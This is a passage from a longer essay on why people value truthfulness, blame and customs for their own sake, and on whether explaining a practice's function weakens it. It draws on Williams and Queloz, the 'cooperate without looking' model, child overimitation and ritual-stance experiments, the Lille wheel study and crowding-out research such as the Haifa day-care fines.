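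The free-rider problem is a weaker reason than it seems for thinking that people must value truthfulness for itself, because groups can deal with free riders in other ways. Queloz grants that a society could in principle reward truthfulness with material benefits so systematically that nobody would need to value it for itself. In a small group, the woman's neighbors may find the tree the next day and refuse to tell her anything more. Williams's argument is strongest where nobody can check what a person says, as when a man reports something he saw alone or tells a friend what he really thinks of her chances. In general, a practice is likely to depend more on non-instrumental motives when it is harder for people to monitor and reward one another.

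### Blame

Queloz (2021), in *The Self-Effacing Functionality of Blame*, applies the same idea to blame, which people use to enforce many other practices. Some philosophers regard blame as an instrument for regulating behavior. Others object that people blame someone because he did wrong, not because blaming him will be useful. Queloz thinks both are right. As Prescott-Couch (2024) summarizes the argument in *The Philosopher as Reverse-Engineer*, blame aligns a community's moral sensibilities by alerting and sanctioning members who respond too little to what the community counts as moral reasons. But blame can do this only if people justify it by those reasons and not by its effects.

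Suppose a woman blames her brother for missing their mother's operation, and he asks why. If she says that he had promised to come and their mother was frightened, he can deny it, offer an excuse or apologize. If she says that blame tends to make brothers more attentive, he learns that she wants to change his behavior, but not that he did anything wrong. He may suspect that she would have blamed him even if he had been ill, as long as it worked. He then has little reason to feel guilty, so the blame is less likely to make him more attentive.

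Neighbors who reproach a man for staying away from a house of mourning are in the same position. They can tell him that he owed the family a visit, but they would sound odd, and probably achieve less, if they told him that reproaches keep attendance up. They could all know this to be true without weakening the reproach, as long as they did not give it as their reason.

### Knowing the function and keeping the value

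Queloz distinguishes self-effacing functions from functions that a practice can serve only while people are unaware of them. An example of the second kind is a story that a spirit lives in the well, which keeps children from falling in but no longer frightens them once they learn why adults tell it. A self-effacing function requires only that people have a motive for the practice other than its function, and they may keep that motive after they learn what the function is. Prescott-Couch quotes Queloz's view that knowing the function may even encourage people to engage in the practice with confidence.

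The philosopher Colin McGinn, in a review of Williams's book, doubted that this position was stable. He thought an account of what truthfulness does could show only that it has instrumental value, and that Williams's argument looked like thinly disguised utilitarianism. The position most resembles indirect utilitarianism, the view that only well-being matters in the end but that people produce more of it if they do not always aim at it. An indirect utilitarian may therefore approve of people who value truthfulness for itself, and try to be one of them, while believing on reflection that it matters only as a means. Williams had long attacked this combination as unstable. A person cannot easily believe both that truthfulness is valuable in itself and that it is valuable only for its results, even if she acts on the first belief and keeps the second for moments of reflection, which Joseph Butler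 called the "cool hour".

Queloz replies that Williams's account does not require truthfulness to be valuable only because it is useful. A thing can be valuable in itself and also be useful. Strictly speaking, the useful thing in his account is people's attitude of valuing truthfulness, rather than truthfulness itself. Similarly, a man who learns that people with close friends live longer has learned about the effects of being attached to friends, not that his friend Anna is a means to a longer life, and he need not start to see her that way.

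Indirect utilitarianism and Williams's view also differ about what justifies a particular act. Suppose a lie would do slightly more good than the truth. An indirect utilitarian who refuses to tell it may think, on reflection, that her refusal was a small loss, acceptable because the disposition behind it is generally useful. Williams gives more authority to the fact that truthfulness matters in itself than to the fact that life goes better when people think it does. On his view, the second fact mainly explains why people value truthfulness.

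In *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering* (2024), Queloz restates this as a difference between two kinds of reason. A first-order reason is one a person responds to when using a concept, such as the reason not to lie to a friend. A second-order reason is a reason to have the concept at all. Learning that a community depends on people who value the truth gives her a second-order reason but no additional reason not to lie to her friend, so in his view the two kinds cannot compete. It may just relieve her worry that her regard for truth is a relic.

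He allows that second-order reasons can affect first-order ones in one way. If a person looks for a reason to have a concept and finds none, or finds reasons against having it, she may lose confidence in it. The reasons it gave her will then no longer seem like reasons to her, as happened with chastity. Longworth (2021), in *Vindicating Reasons*, thinks this loss of confidence may be unwarranted, because a person who already holds a value may have good reasons for it that nobody could have had before holding it. An account of how people came to hold the value would have to leave those reasons out. So a person who hears that sociologists can find no use for a custom she loves need not conclude that it is worthless.

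Queloz and Williams both acknowledge limits to what the explanation can achieve. It gives people who already care about truthfulness a reason to remain confident, but a determined liar, like Hume's knave, can accept all of it and still see no reason to stop lying.

### Whether everything becomes a means

Prescott-Couch accepts that people may need to think about truthfulness non-instrumentally, but doubts that this answers the complaint. If the best explanation of why truthfulness matters is that people need to treat it as mattering, then it ultimately still matters only as a means. He also denies that Williams's two conditions are sufficient for intrinsic value. He imagines a community that believes prayer to Jesus Christ is valuable in itself. The belief fits with their other values, and without it they would fall into selfishness, conflict and despair. He thinks it doesn't follow that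 their prayer has intrinsic value, which seems to depend partly on whether Jesus Christ exists.

Queloz answers the first point by denying that the needs in question must be basic ones such as food or cooperation. They can reflect anything people intelligibly care about, so explaining values by needs does not reduce every value to a few simple ones. His answer to the second depends on who is judging. An ethnographer can record that a community values prayer for itself and still deny, by her own standards, that prayer is valuable for itself. But people who examine one of their own values and find a good explanation of why they hold it will see no gap between what they value and what is valuable.

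This reply works better for truthfulness than for prayer. A person who prays does so partly because she believes that someone hears her. Learning that prayer promotes charity gives her no evidence either way, and if she comes to doubt that anyone hears her, the good effects of prayer will not restore the belief. She can go on valuing truthfulness without a belief of this kind, as long as she still cares about other people and dislikes deception.

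### Whether the function is the real one

Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, makes a different objection. He doubts that anyone can discover the function of an actual practice by imagining a simplified society, and therefore that such a story gives people a reason to keep the practice. He does not deny that a value can survive knowledge of its function.

Smyth gives the example of hunting. In a simplified model of a society where food is scarce and nobody provides for those without it, people would take up hunting to feed themselves. People in rich countries also need food and live near animals, but most of them do not hunt, and those who do would not starve if they stopped. Described generally enough, the two situations match, but the function of hunting has changed. Smyth concludes that the comparison holds only if the conditions that made the practice likely to develop in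 the model also exist in the real society.

Smyth also tells a deliberately silly story about elves with skin of five colors. They take turns at every job, so nobody becomes good at anything, until they assign jobs by color and prosper. Real societies also need a division of labor and contain people of different colors, so the same reasoning would imply that racial concepts exist to solve this problem and that people should be grateful for them. Smyth finds this absurd and offensive, and thinks history shows why. He cites Charles Mills, who argued from historical sources that Europeans developed racial concepts to rationalize conquest and slavery. If people need historical evidence to tell a good story from a bad one, Smyth asks why they should not start with the evidence and leave out the imaginary society.

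Two points in Queloz's 2024 article, which answers other critics, bear on Smyth's argument. He holds that a simplified model can be the first phase of a historical explanation, as it was for Williams, who went on to discuss ancient Greece and eighteenth-century France. He also says that these explanations support a practice only for someone who cares about the need the practice serves. In another of Smyth's cases, an enslaved person hears that property rights keep the peace. She would be better off with no property rights at all, because they make her someone's property. On Queloz's view, the explanation need not give her any reason to support them.

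That avoids an ugly conclusion but does not establish what any practice is for, and on this point Smyth has the stronger argument. An imagined society can suggest a function for a custom, but the suggestion still needs evidence about the people who keep the custom, as does the isolation account of mourning visits.

Smyth's discussion of race also shows that a practice can require sincere motives and still be evil. He points out that many participants in the slave trade sincerely believed that Africans were inferior, and that the practice required this belief. Merely agreeing to say so because it made them rich would not have been enough. Racial belief resembled truthfulness in that it served its function only because people did not hold it for the sake of that function. But a slave trader who understood and accepted Mills's explanation would find it hard to keep the belief, whereas an honest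 person who accepts Williams's explanation can go on being honest.

These cases differ in whether a person still has first-order reasons after hearing the explanation, and the dispute about self-effacing functions depends on this difference. The slave trader has none, because his reasons rested on a falsehood that served his interests. The honest person still has a reason not to lie to her friend, who trusts her and would be hurt. A neighbor who hears the isolation account can likewise still think that he owes the bereaved family a visit. Queloz shows that a person can consistently keep such a reason while knowing its function. This leaves open whether people do keep it, and whether it moves them as strongly as before. First-order and functional reasons may not conflict logically, but a person can still attend to one and forget the other.

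### Cooperating without looking

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives a more exact account of why a practice might need motives that do not depend on the case at hand. It models a relationship between two people in which one faces a temptation in each round, usually small but occasionally very large. She can look at how large it is before deciding whether to cooperate, or she can cooperate without looking. Her partner sees both whether she looked and what she did, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

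Suppose she gains 1 from each round of cooperation and the relationship continues after each round with probability 0.9. It then lasts ten rounds on average, counting the present one, so it is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to her. If she defects, she gets the temptation instead and her partner leaves. The temptation is worth 2 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2, so it averages 1.6 + 4 = 5.6.

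If she looks, she cooperates when she sees 2, because the relationship is worth more than that, and defects when she sees 20. Suppose her partner gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 5 when she defects. If she always looks, he can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 from each round, so he does better not to deal with her. If she never looks, he gains 1 in every round, and the relationship is worth 10 to him too. He should therefore leave as soon as he sees her look, even if she then cooperates.

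Given that he will leave, she has no reason to look. Once he has seen her look, the relationship is over, and she may as well take whatever the temptation offers, which is 5.6 on average. If she does not look, she can expect 10. In general, let *a* be her gain from cooperating, *w* the probability of another round, and *p* the probability of the small temptation *c*₁ rather than the large one *c*₂. Cooperating without looking is worth her while if

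*a* / (1 − *w*) > *pc*₁ + (1 − *p*)*c*₂.

Her partner has reason to insist on it if two further conditions hold. The large temptation must exceed *a*/(1 − *w*), so that she would give in if she looked. His expected payoff per round from someone who looks, *pb* − (1 − *p*)*d*, must also be negative, where *b* is his gain when she cooperates and *d* his loss when she defects. If he lost only 2 from a defection, he could expect 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 a round, and could tolerate her looking.

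The arrangement can fail in two ways. First, the temptations may be too large. If the large one were 60 instead of 20, the average temptation would be 13.6, and she would do better to defect and let him leave. Second, she may be able to look in secret. If she looks once without his knowing, cooperates if the temptation is 2 and defects if it is 20, and never looks again, she can expect 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.2 × 20 = 12, which is more than the 10 she can expect from never looking. He would have to notice and leave at least 28 percent of the time to remove her incentive to look. So people who rely on one another's motives need signs of them, such as hesitation, questions about what they would give up, or a long record of turning up at inconvenient times.

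The model supports Queloz's third condition without assuming that anyone is unselfish. Each person has reason to want a partner who does not calculate, and to be one if others can tell. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak thought the model might explain why people admire those who act on principle and why friends do not keep count of favors. But not looking is weaker than valuing something for itself. If the woman in the example happens to learn that today's temptation is worth 20, her policy of not looking gives her no reason to resist it, since the relationship is worth only 10. A woman who values loyalty to her partner for itself may still resist. When people cannot avoid seeing what they could gain, a group needs members who value loyalty in this way.

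### Do people trust those who do not calculate?

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In one, participants chose whether to help someone at a cost to themselves, and could find out the cost before deciding. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted the uncalculating helpers more than the calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers did prove more trustworthy. Hoffman and Nowak, who had helped to build the model, also worked on this research, so independent confirmation would be useful.

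Other experiments tested whether people trust those who follow moral rules. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reported five studies using dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants preferred social partners who refused the sacrifice, and trusted them more in economic games. *Trust, Trolleys and Social Dilemmas* (Bostyn and Roets, 2017), an independent study using a different method, also found that people regard those who refuse as more trustworthy.

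These results are weaker evidence for the model than they first appear, because someone who would kill one person to save five is willing to kill as well as to calculate. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, separated two kinds of utilitarian judgment in an experiment with 23,929 participants in 22 countries. Participants trusted leaders less when the leaders endorsed harming some people to help a larger number, but more when they endorsed giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, which is just as utilitarian. So people seem to distrust those who might sacrifice them, rather than reasoning about consequences as such.

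Observers can also be mistaken. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) found that participants expected people who refused the sacrifice in one such dilemma to be more trustworthy and more generous to strangers than those who accepted it, but they were no more trustworthy or generous. The helpers in Jordan's experiments gave better evidence of their character, perhaps because they agreed to help without checking the cost and then had to pay it. A selfish person can refuse to push a man in a hypothetical dilemma without giving anything up.

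### Whether knowing the function is a way of looking

The woman in the model knows what her restraint is good for. She knows how much the relationship is worth, how large the temptations are on average, and why her partner would leave if she looked at how large today's temptation is. Knowing all this does not make her look, so she does not learn the size of today's temptation. Similarly, a neighbor may know that mourning visits relieve isolation, and believe that they do so partly because people come without asking whether each visit is worth the trouble, which gives him a reason not to ask either.

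But what he knows also makes looking easier, because he can now tell from the number of cars outside a widow's house whether his visit is needed. In the model, a person looks at what she would give up by cooperating. He can also look at how much good his visit will do, and he may hardly be able to avoid noticing. Whether the cars keep him away depends on whether he still thinks he owes the visit.

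Knowing a custom's function should therefore do more harm when people can easily see whether the function applies in a particular case. Suppose that greeting strangers on the street makes a town more trusting over many years. A resident who learns this can't tell whether greeting a particular stranger matters, so he can't use the function to decide which greetings to skip. He might still reason that a single greeting makes no difference, as Hume's knave does about theft.

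The trust experiments do not establish how often people respond in these ways. The researchers let participants check a cost, or told them about people who had made moral judgments, but did not teach them why uncalculating people make good partners and then test whether they began to calculate. Such an experiment would also have to measure how others respond to someone who has learned the explanation. A widow might be uneasy if a visitor explained to her what visits are for, since she could take it as a sign that he had weighed whether to come. She would learn more about him from whether he came in bad weather when the house was already full.

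## Copying practices whose workings are not understood

Psychologists call an action causally opaque if the person performing or copying it cannot see how it contributes to its goal. For example, a neighbor may know that mourning visits relieve loneliness but not know how it helps for visitors to stay silent until the mourner speaks. A functional explanation usually covers a custom as a whole, so people who hear one have to decide for themselves what to do about the details it does not mention.

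### Why people copy steps that seem to do nothing

Some medieval remedies require the preparer to sing four Ave Marias. People had no watches but knew how long an Ave Maria took, so the singing may have timed the preparation. An apprentice who thought the singing served only to win God's favor, and did not care about that, might have left it out and spoiled the medicine. One who copied every step would have made the medicine correctly without knowing what the singing was for.

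Copying every step of a practice makes sense when each step takes little effort and leaving out one that matters would do much more harm. Suppose a recipe has ten steps. Each takes one unit of effort, and leaving out a step that matters does harm equal to fifty units. A learner should then copy any step that has more than a 2 percent chance of mattering. If she gives each step a 20 percent chance, she should copy all ten, even though she expects eight of them to be useless. If a wrong omission did only three units of harm, the threshold would be 33 percent, and she would do better to skip them all. Xunzi's traveler, who keeps to the river markers because he does not know how deep the water is, is like the learner in the first case, where a wrong omission does great harm.

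Children also copy steps that visibly do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. In the experiment that first showed this, children of three and four watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent box, and they copied both the actions that helped and those that plainly did not. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) write in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out any action they can see is irrelevant.

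Some psychologists think that children copy an adult's deliberate actions because they assume the actions have a purpose, and drop the useless ones later. Others think that children copy because they want to be like the adult, or because they take the whole sequence to be the correct way to do the task. Schleihauf and Hoehl tested these ideas on 61 German children of about five and a half. The children first saw one experimenter tear up a colleague's drawing and another comfort the colleague. One of these two then showed them how to get a marble out of a box, adding four unnecessary actions. The children copied the unnecessary actions as often from the experimenter who had torn up the drawing as from the kind one.

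The other experimenter then showed them the short way. Children now copied fewer of the unnecessary actions. Those who had learned the long way from the unkind experimenter performed no more of these actions than children who had seen no demonstration, while those who had learned it from the kind one still performed some. So children drop a step when they find out it is unnecessary, but less completely when they like the person who taught it. Adults who hear that part of a custom does nothing may also drop it less completely if they like the people who taught them the custom.

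### What an explanation leaves out

An explanation can also lead people to drop a step that does matter, simply because the explanation leaves it out. Some loss of confidence in an unmentioned step is reasonable, since a person who understood the custom would probably have mentioned the step if it mattered. How much is reasonable depends on how complete the explanation is. Let *p* be the learner's earlier estimate that a step matters, and *m* the share of important steps that the explainer would mention. If he never mentions a useless step, the chance that an unmentioned one matters is

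*p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + 1 − *p*).

The earlier estimate of 20 percent falls to about 11 percent for the steps an explainer leaves out if he identifies half of the important ones, and to 2.4 percent if he identifies nine-tenths. Even 2.4 percent is above the 2 percent threshold, so the learner should keep copying the unmentioned steps unless the explainer identifies more than about 92 percent of the important ones. A sociologist who has explained why a custom exists is unlikely to have identified that many, because he was not trying to find out what each step does, but his listeners may still treat his account as complete.

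People may also lose details without deciding to drop them. Froese and Leavens (2014) argue in *The direct perception hypothesis* that people who see what an action is for tend to overlook the exact movements, whereas people who don't understand the action pay attention to its form. A visitor who thinks of the set phrase at the end of a mourning visit as a way to say something kind may remember the kindness and forget the words. Froese and Leavens expected people to imitate less as practices became more familiar. But Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) found in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* that overimitation increased with age among 94 children aged five to eight, even though the objects were familiar. Not understanding a practice may help people notice its details, but it does not seem to be the main reason they copy them.

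### The wheel experiment

An experiment in Lille, France, published in 2019, tested whether people can improve a device over several generations without understanding it, and what happens when they pass on explanations. The device was a wheel that rolled about a meter down a sloping track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of twelve positions, for 20,736 possible arrangements. Two things determined its speed. Weights close to the axle made the wheel easier to spin, and a center of mass above and to one side of the axle could help it start faster. Moving weights outward to get a better start also made the wheel harder to spin, so the best arrangement was a compromise.

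The researchers arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and earned more money for faster wheels. The next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds, and a student also earned more if the next one did well. After the five attempts, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there was no difference.

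The wheels' average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 meters an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. The students' understanding did not improve. They answered an average of 4.60 questions correctly in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. Guessing would have produced about 3.3.

In another 14 chains of five students, each student also wrote the next student a theory of up to 340 characters, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when". Passing on theories did not noticeably change how quickly the wheels improved. It also did little for overall understanding, though students in the last generation understood the wheel slightly better if they had inherited a theory.

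The theories did change what people tried. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory that was correct about the distance of the weights from the axle but did not mention the center of mass. They mostly built compact, balanced wheels. On test questions about the distance of the weights, they did better than students without a theory, but they did worse on questions about the center of mass. The 17 who inherited a theory only about the center of mass built unbalanced wheels and had the opposite test results. Only six inherited a theory that covered both factors, and the other 18 inherited irrelevant theories.

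Some students had inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced or only unbalanced wheels, and they had the same gaps in their understanding as students who had inherited one-sided theories. This suggests that those theories limited understanding by narrowing what people tried, since a student who never moves the center of mass cannot learn how it affects the wheel.

None of this made the wheels slower. The problem had only two factors, so better knowledge of one made up for worse knowledge of the other. The researchers expected that with many factors, better knowledge of one would not make up for worse knowledge of all the rest, but they did not test this. The analysis of what students tried was exploratory, and the groups with one-sided theories were small.

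Customs probably resemble the harder kind of problem, and mistakes in them are harder to notice. A student who made a bad change saw a lower speed on the screen within a minute, but a congregation that shortens its funerals may never find out what it has lost. A mistake based on a partial explanation could therefore last much longer. But the researchers had asked the students to change the wheel. A person who repeats a custom as she learned it is not searching for a better version, so a theory cannot narrow her search. The experiment is therefore a closer model of people who reform a custom than of people who follow it.

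A partial explanation can also stop people from looking for further functions. In an earlier experiment, children who learned what a toy was for explored it less and were less likely to discover its other functions. A congregant who heard that the Kaddish helps mourners could likewise overlook that it helps fill the daily quorum.

### What bow-makers know

The Hadza are foragers in Tanzania who depend on bows for hunting. In a 2021 study, researchers interviewed skilled Hadza bow-makers about the trade-offs in building a bow and compared their answers with experiments and engineering research. The bow-makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, and some of their important design choices seemed to follow custom. The researchers found no statistical evidence that older bow-makers understood more, or that some knew significantly more than others, although earlier reports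 had described certain Hadza as especially knowledgeable.

So a complex tool can develop among people who only partly understand it, and their partial understanding can still help. In Lille, the students tended to place the center of mass where it would help the wheel or at least not hinder it, and the researchers thought this had certainly sped up the improvement. People who follow a custom may also partly understand it. Someone who has been in mourning knows things about visits from experience, and can compare a new explanation with what she remembers.

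### Means to an end, or the way it is done

Psychologists distinguish between two stances people can take toward an unfamiliar action. In the ritual stance, they see it as something to be done in the prescribed way because that is how it is done, while in the instrumental stance they see it as a means to a result. For example, lighting a candle can be a ritual to remember the dead or a practical step in finding a lost key. If a functional explanation moves people from the ritual stance to the instrumental one, they may become more willing to vary the action.

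Experiments with children support part of this. Cristine Legare and colleagues showed simple sequences of actions with objects to two samples of children, 57 aged four and five and 211 aged four to six, according to Neuroscience News' *Selective Imitation Makes For Precocious Social Learners*. Children copied more exactly when the sequence looked like a convention, for instance because the objects ended up where they had started, and made up more of their own actions when it produced a visible result.

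The wording of a demonstration can affect how closely children copy it. In one study, children aged three to six watched a video of a woman removing pegs from a board. Those who heard "she always does it this way" copied her closely and said they had to. Those who heard "she gets pegs up" copied her less closely and said they could do what they wanted. In a study by Clegg and Legare, the model made a necklace, touching each bead to her forehead before stringing it. Children were more likely to copy the touch if they heard that everyone did it this way than if they heard only that she was going to make a necklace. *A cross-cultural comparison of children's imitative flexibility* (Clegg and Legare, 2016) extended this research to 142 children aged six to eight in the United States and Vanuatu, an island country in the South Pacific. The children from Vanuatu also copied conventional actions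 more closely than instrumental ones.

*Imitation and innovation* (Legare and Nielsen, 2015) predicts that as people gain experience of a skill, they copy less and innovate more, but that they keep copying conventions closely however experienced they are. If so, a custom that people come to regard as a technique might change little at first, then faster as they grow confident in it.

Other experiments found smaller effects or none. In one, three- and five-year-olds copied useless actions just as often whether the experimenter presented the actions as a way to ring a bell or as an activity with its own made-up name. But when a puppet later left those actions out, children who had heard the made-up name were more likely to protest. This difference in protest could still matter to a custom, which may well depend on whether people object when others neglect it.

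Moraru, Gomez and McGuigan (2016), in *Developmental changes in the influence of conventional and instrumental cues on over-imitation*, tested 185 children aged three to six at Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter told some children that she would show them "how" to get a toy out of a box, and others that she would show them "one way" to do it. She then got the toy out using a method that included five useless actions. On average, the first group copied 2.5 of the useless actions and the second copied 2.1. Nearly all of this difference came from the youngest children. The older ones mostly copied the useless actions whichever wording they heard.

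The experimenter also gave some children something close to an explanation, telling them that a few of her actions were silly and not needed to get the toy, and that they should try not to do them. These children still performed 1.9 useless actions on average, compared with 2.4 among children who had heard only that it was their turn, a difference just short of statistical significance. The experimenter did not say which actions were silly, so some children may have been unsure what to leave out, although they could see inside the transparent box. The result suggests that people can hear that steps are unnecessary and still perform many of them.

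### Adults and objects set apart by ritual

Children might copy useless actions only because an adult is in charge. Kapitány and Nielsen (2015), in *Adopting the ritual stance*, studied adults who did not have to copy anything. In their first experiment, 474 people watched videos of a man preparing drinks. In some videos he wiped a glass with a cloth, and in others he waved the cloth at the glass without touching it, so the action could have no physical effect. Viewers thought the glasses he had waved the cloth at were physically unchanged, but rated them as more special and more desirable than glasses he had handled in an ordinary way. The effect was stronger when the researchers had described the actions as part of an established ceremony.

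In a follow-up that bears more directly on explanation, *The ritual stance and the precaution system*, Kapitány and Nielsen (2017) showed similar actions to 484 American adults and varied whether they gave the viewers a purpose for them, such as a blessing or a curse. Opaque actions made an object seem more special whether or not viewers were given a purpose. But a blessing is a purpose within the ritual, like the participants' reasons for a custom. Viewers might have reacted differently if they had heard that the gesture makes groups more cohesive.

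It is also uncertain whether ritual actions change how people regard objects. In *Ritualized Objects* (Kapitány and Nielsen, 2019), a preregistered experiment with 101 adults, ritual actions alone did not have this effect, though participants remembered them in more detail than ordinary actions. In *An experimental examination of object-directed ritualized action in children across two cultures*, Kapitány, Davis and colleagues (2018) tested 93 children in Australia and 109 in Vanuatu. Each child chose between two identical stickers in separate bowls after an experimenter had either gestured toward one bowl or cleaned it. The children did not prefer the sticker from the ritually treated bowl.

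### Whether people take one stance at a time

Bifocal stance theory, set out in 2022, uses the instrumental and ritual stances to explain how cultures both preserve and change their practices. On this theory, people can shift between the two stances toward the same practice, much as someone wearing bifocals looks through different parts of the lens. Social cues and how prominent the end goal is influence which stance they take. In the ritual stance they attend to each gesture and copy it, and in the instrumental stance they attend to the goal and feel free to improve on the method. A person who learns what a custom does would not have to give up the ritual stance for good. She might think about a funeral custom's effects while reading about it and take the ritual stance again at the next funeral.

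Some evidence fits poorly with the earlier idea of two stances. Schleihauf and Hoehl point out that children readily copy useless actions that touch the box, such as pushing a lever, but rarely copy ones that do not, such as clapping. If useless actions prompted the ritual stance, children should copy the clap at least as readily, since it is more obviously useless. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children copy lever-pushing without thinking about its purpose, and consider their social motives only when something makes them stop and think. On their view, much copying involves neither stance.

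The ritual stance may also describe actual rituals badly. *Causal Opacity or Causal Translucence*, which discusses ancient Greek purifications and oaths, argues that people who perform religious rituals do have some limited sense of how they work. Washing, for example, removes dirt, so people can easily imagine that it removes guilt. Research on Brazilian *simpatias*, rituals for everyday problems, is consistent with this. Brazilians judged *simpatias* more effective if they had more steps, more repetition and a specified time, which is how people might judge a medical treatment. People who think about a ritual this way already regard it partly as a means to an end. A sociologist who explains its social function gives them a rival account of how it works, and they may mind that more than someone who had never thought about its effects.

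Most customs also differ from puzzle boxes in that people see groups follow them. Children copy two people who perform the same actions side by side more closely than one person who performs them twice. But Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, found that 101 children copied a useless action about as often after seeing two people work together as after seeing one person work alone. Seeing several people each do something the same way may be better evidence of a convention than seeing them do it together.

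### From wheels and boxes to social norms

The argument for copying applies only partly to social norms. A bow works or fails regardless of what anyone thinks of it, but many steps in a custom matter because other people expect them. If visitors end a mourning visit with a set phrase, a mourner may notice when someone leaves it out, even if another phrase would have served equally well had everyone adopted it. As with Maimonides's lambs and rams, the choice of wording may be arbitrary even though people are expected to follow it. A visitor could learn this by asking the mourner, but the apprentice could not have learned how long to prepare the medicine by asking anyone.

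Followers of a custom also have reasons that the participants in these experiments lacked. A neighbor may stay silent in a house of mourning out of respect, whatever the silence achieves, while a child at the zoo had no obligation to the experimenter. The experiments on framing therefore probably overestimate how easily an explanation would change an established custom. They may underestimate the effect on people who are just learning one, such as converts or children whose families have stopped observing it, because these people depend more on what their teachers choose to explain.

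The experiments also presented an action as a means to its performer's own goal, such as getting pegs out of a board. A functional explanation describes an effect on the group, which the performer may not want or be able to observe. Such an explanation could prompt the same freedom to improvise, but these results do not show that it would.

The danger of partial explanations applies more directly to customs, because it depends on what people infer from an omission, not on the kind of practice. Suppose a rabbi tells a class that mourning visits prevent isolation. A student might try to cheer up a widow by talking from the moment he arrives, since silence seems a poor remedy for loneliness. But the customary silence may let her decide whether to talk about her husband, about something else or not at all. If the rabbi had said that his explanation did not cover the silence, the student would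 have had less reason to drop it.

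## When payments and self-interested reasons weaken social norms

A new motive for following a custom can weaken an old one. Most research on this concerns money. Crowding out occurs when a payment, a penalty or an appeal to self-interest weakens a moral or social motive. In 1970 Richard Titmuss, a British researcher on social policy, argued that paying blood donors would undermine their sense of civic duty. According to *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997), the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed instead that payment would add to the effect of altruism without weakening it.

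Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, define crowding out by comparing an incentive's effect with the effect it would have had if people's other motives had stayed the same. By this definition, a payment can crowd out part of a motive even when it leads people to do more. In one experiment they describe, German students could contribute to a common fund. Purely selfish students would have given 25 units, but the actual students gave 37 on average. With a large bonus for the highest contributor, selfish students would have given 50 units, and the actual students gave 53. The bonus raised contributions, but the part that self-interest cannot explain fell from 12 units to 3.

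### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known field study, Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in the first half of 1998. The centers closed at four, and if parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. The parents' contract did not mention lateness. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random posted a notice that parents more than ten minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centers withdrew the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

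These six centers averaged 8.0 late pickups per center each week before the fine, 16.4 while it was in force, and 18.7 in the four weeks after it ended. The four centers that never had a fine averaged 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3 over the same periods.

The usual explanation for this result, as Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarize it, is that the fine turned the extra care into a commodity and crowded out the parents' social motives. Parents who had thought of the teacher as generous, and had tried not to take advantage of her, could now buy her time. But Gneezy and Rustichini also proposed an explanation in which parents are entirely selfish. At first, parents did not know how a center would respond to frequent lateness, and it might have expelled the child. The small fine led them to believe that nothing worse would happen. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not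 refute either explanation.

The selfish explanation fits the timing fairly well. Lateness rose over three or four weeks, as it would if parents were cautiously testing what the center would tolerate, and stayed high after the fine ended, as it would if they had learned that the center was lenient. To explain why lateness stayed high, the social norms explanation must also assume that removing the fine does not restore the norm, which Gneezy and Rustichini put as "Once a commodity, always a commodity". This assumption has some theoretical support. In *The Price of a Price*, Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst (2004) model altruists and egoists who all want social approval, and find that withdrawing a payment does not restore the norm and may reduce contributions further.

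Gneezy and Rustichini found the same pattern in a follow-up at ten centers, described in a short preliminary report, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). This time they had records for each family, and lateness increased most in families that had already been late most often. If the fine worked by destroying consideration for the teachers, one might expect the most considerate parents to change most, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite several experiments in which crowding out was greatest among people with the strongest social motives. In the follow-up, it looks more as if habitual latecomers discovered that lateness was cheap. But some parents may have been punctual only because their jobs ended early, so the follow-up does not settle which explanation is right.

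### A nuclear waste site in Switzerland

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, then asked the same people again with an offer of compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that acceptance among 305 residents fell from 50.8 percent to 24.6 percent when money was offered, and that the amount made no difference. It also reports a second survey of 206 residents, in which acceptance fell from 41.0 percent to 27.4 percent.

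The selfish explanation of the Haifa result does not apply here, because nobody was getting away with anything. People may have seen the site as a civic burden that somebody had to accept, until the offer made it look like a sale. They may also have taken the money as a sign that the site was dangerous, or as a bribe that a decent person would refuse in front of an interviewer. The researchers recorded answers, not votes, and people who are asked the same question twice may think the interviewer expects a different answer.

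### How an incentive could weaken a motive

An incentive may change what kind of situation people think they are in. In another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe alongside the day-care study, people received 60 shekels for answering fifty questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those told nothing about extra pay. The tiny reward apparently made them treat the test as badly paid work. Without it, they might have felt they owed the researchers an effort.

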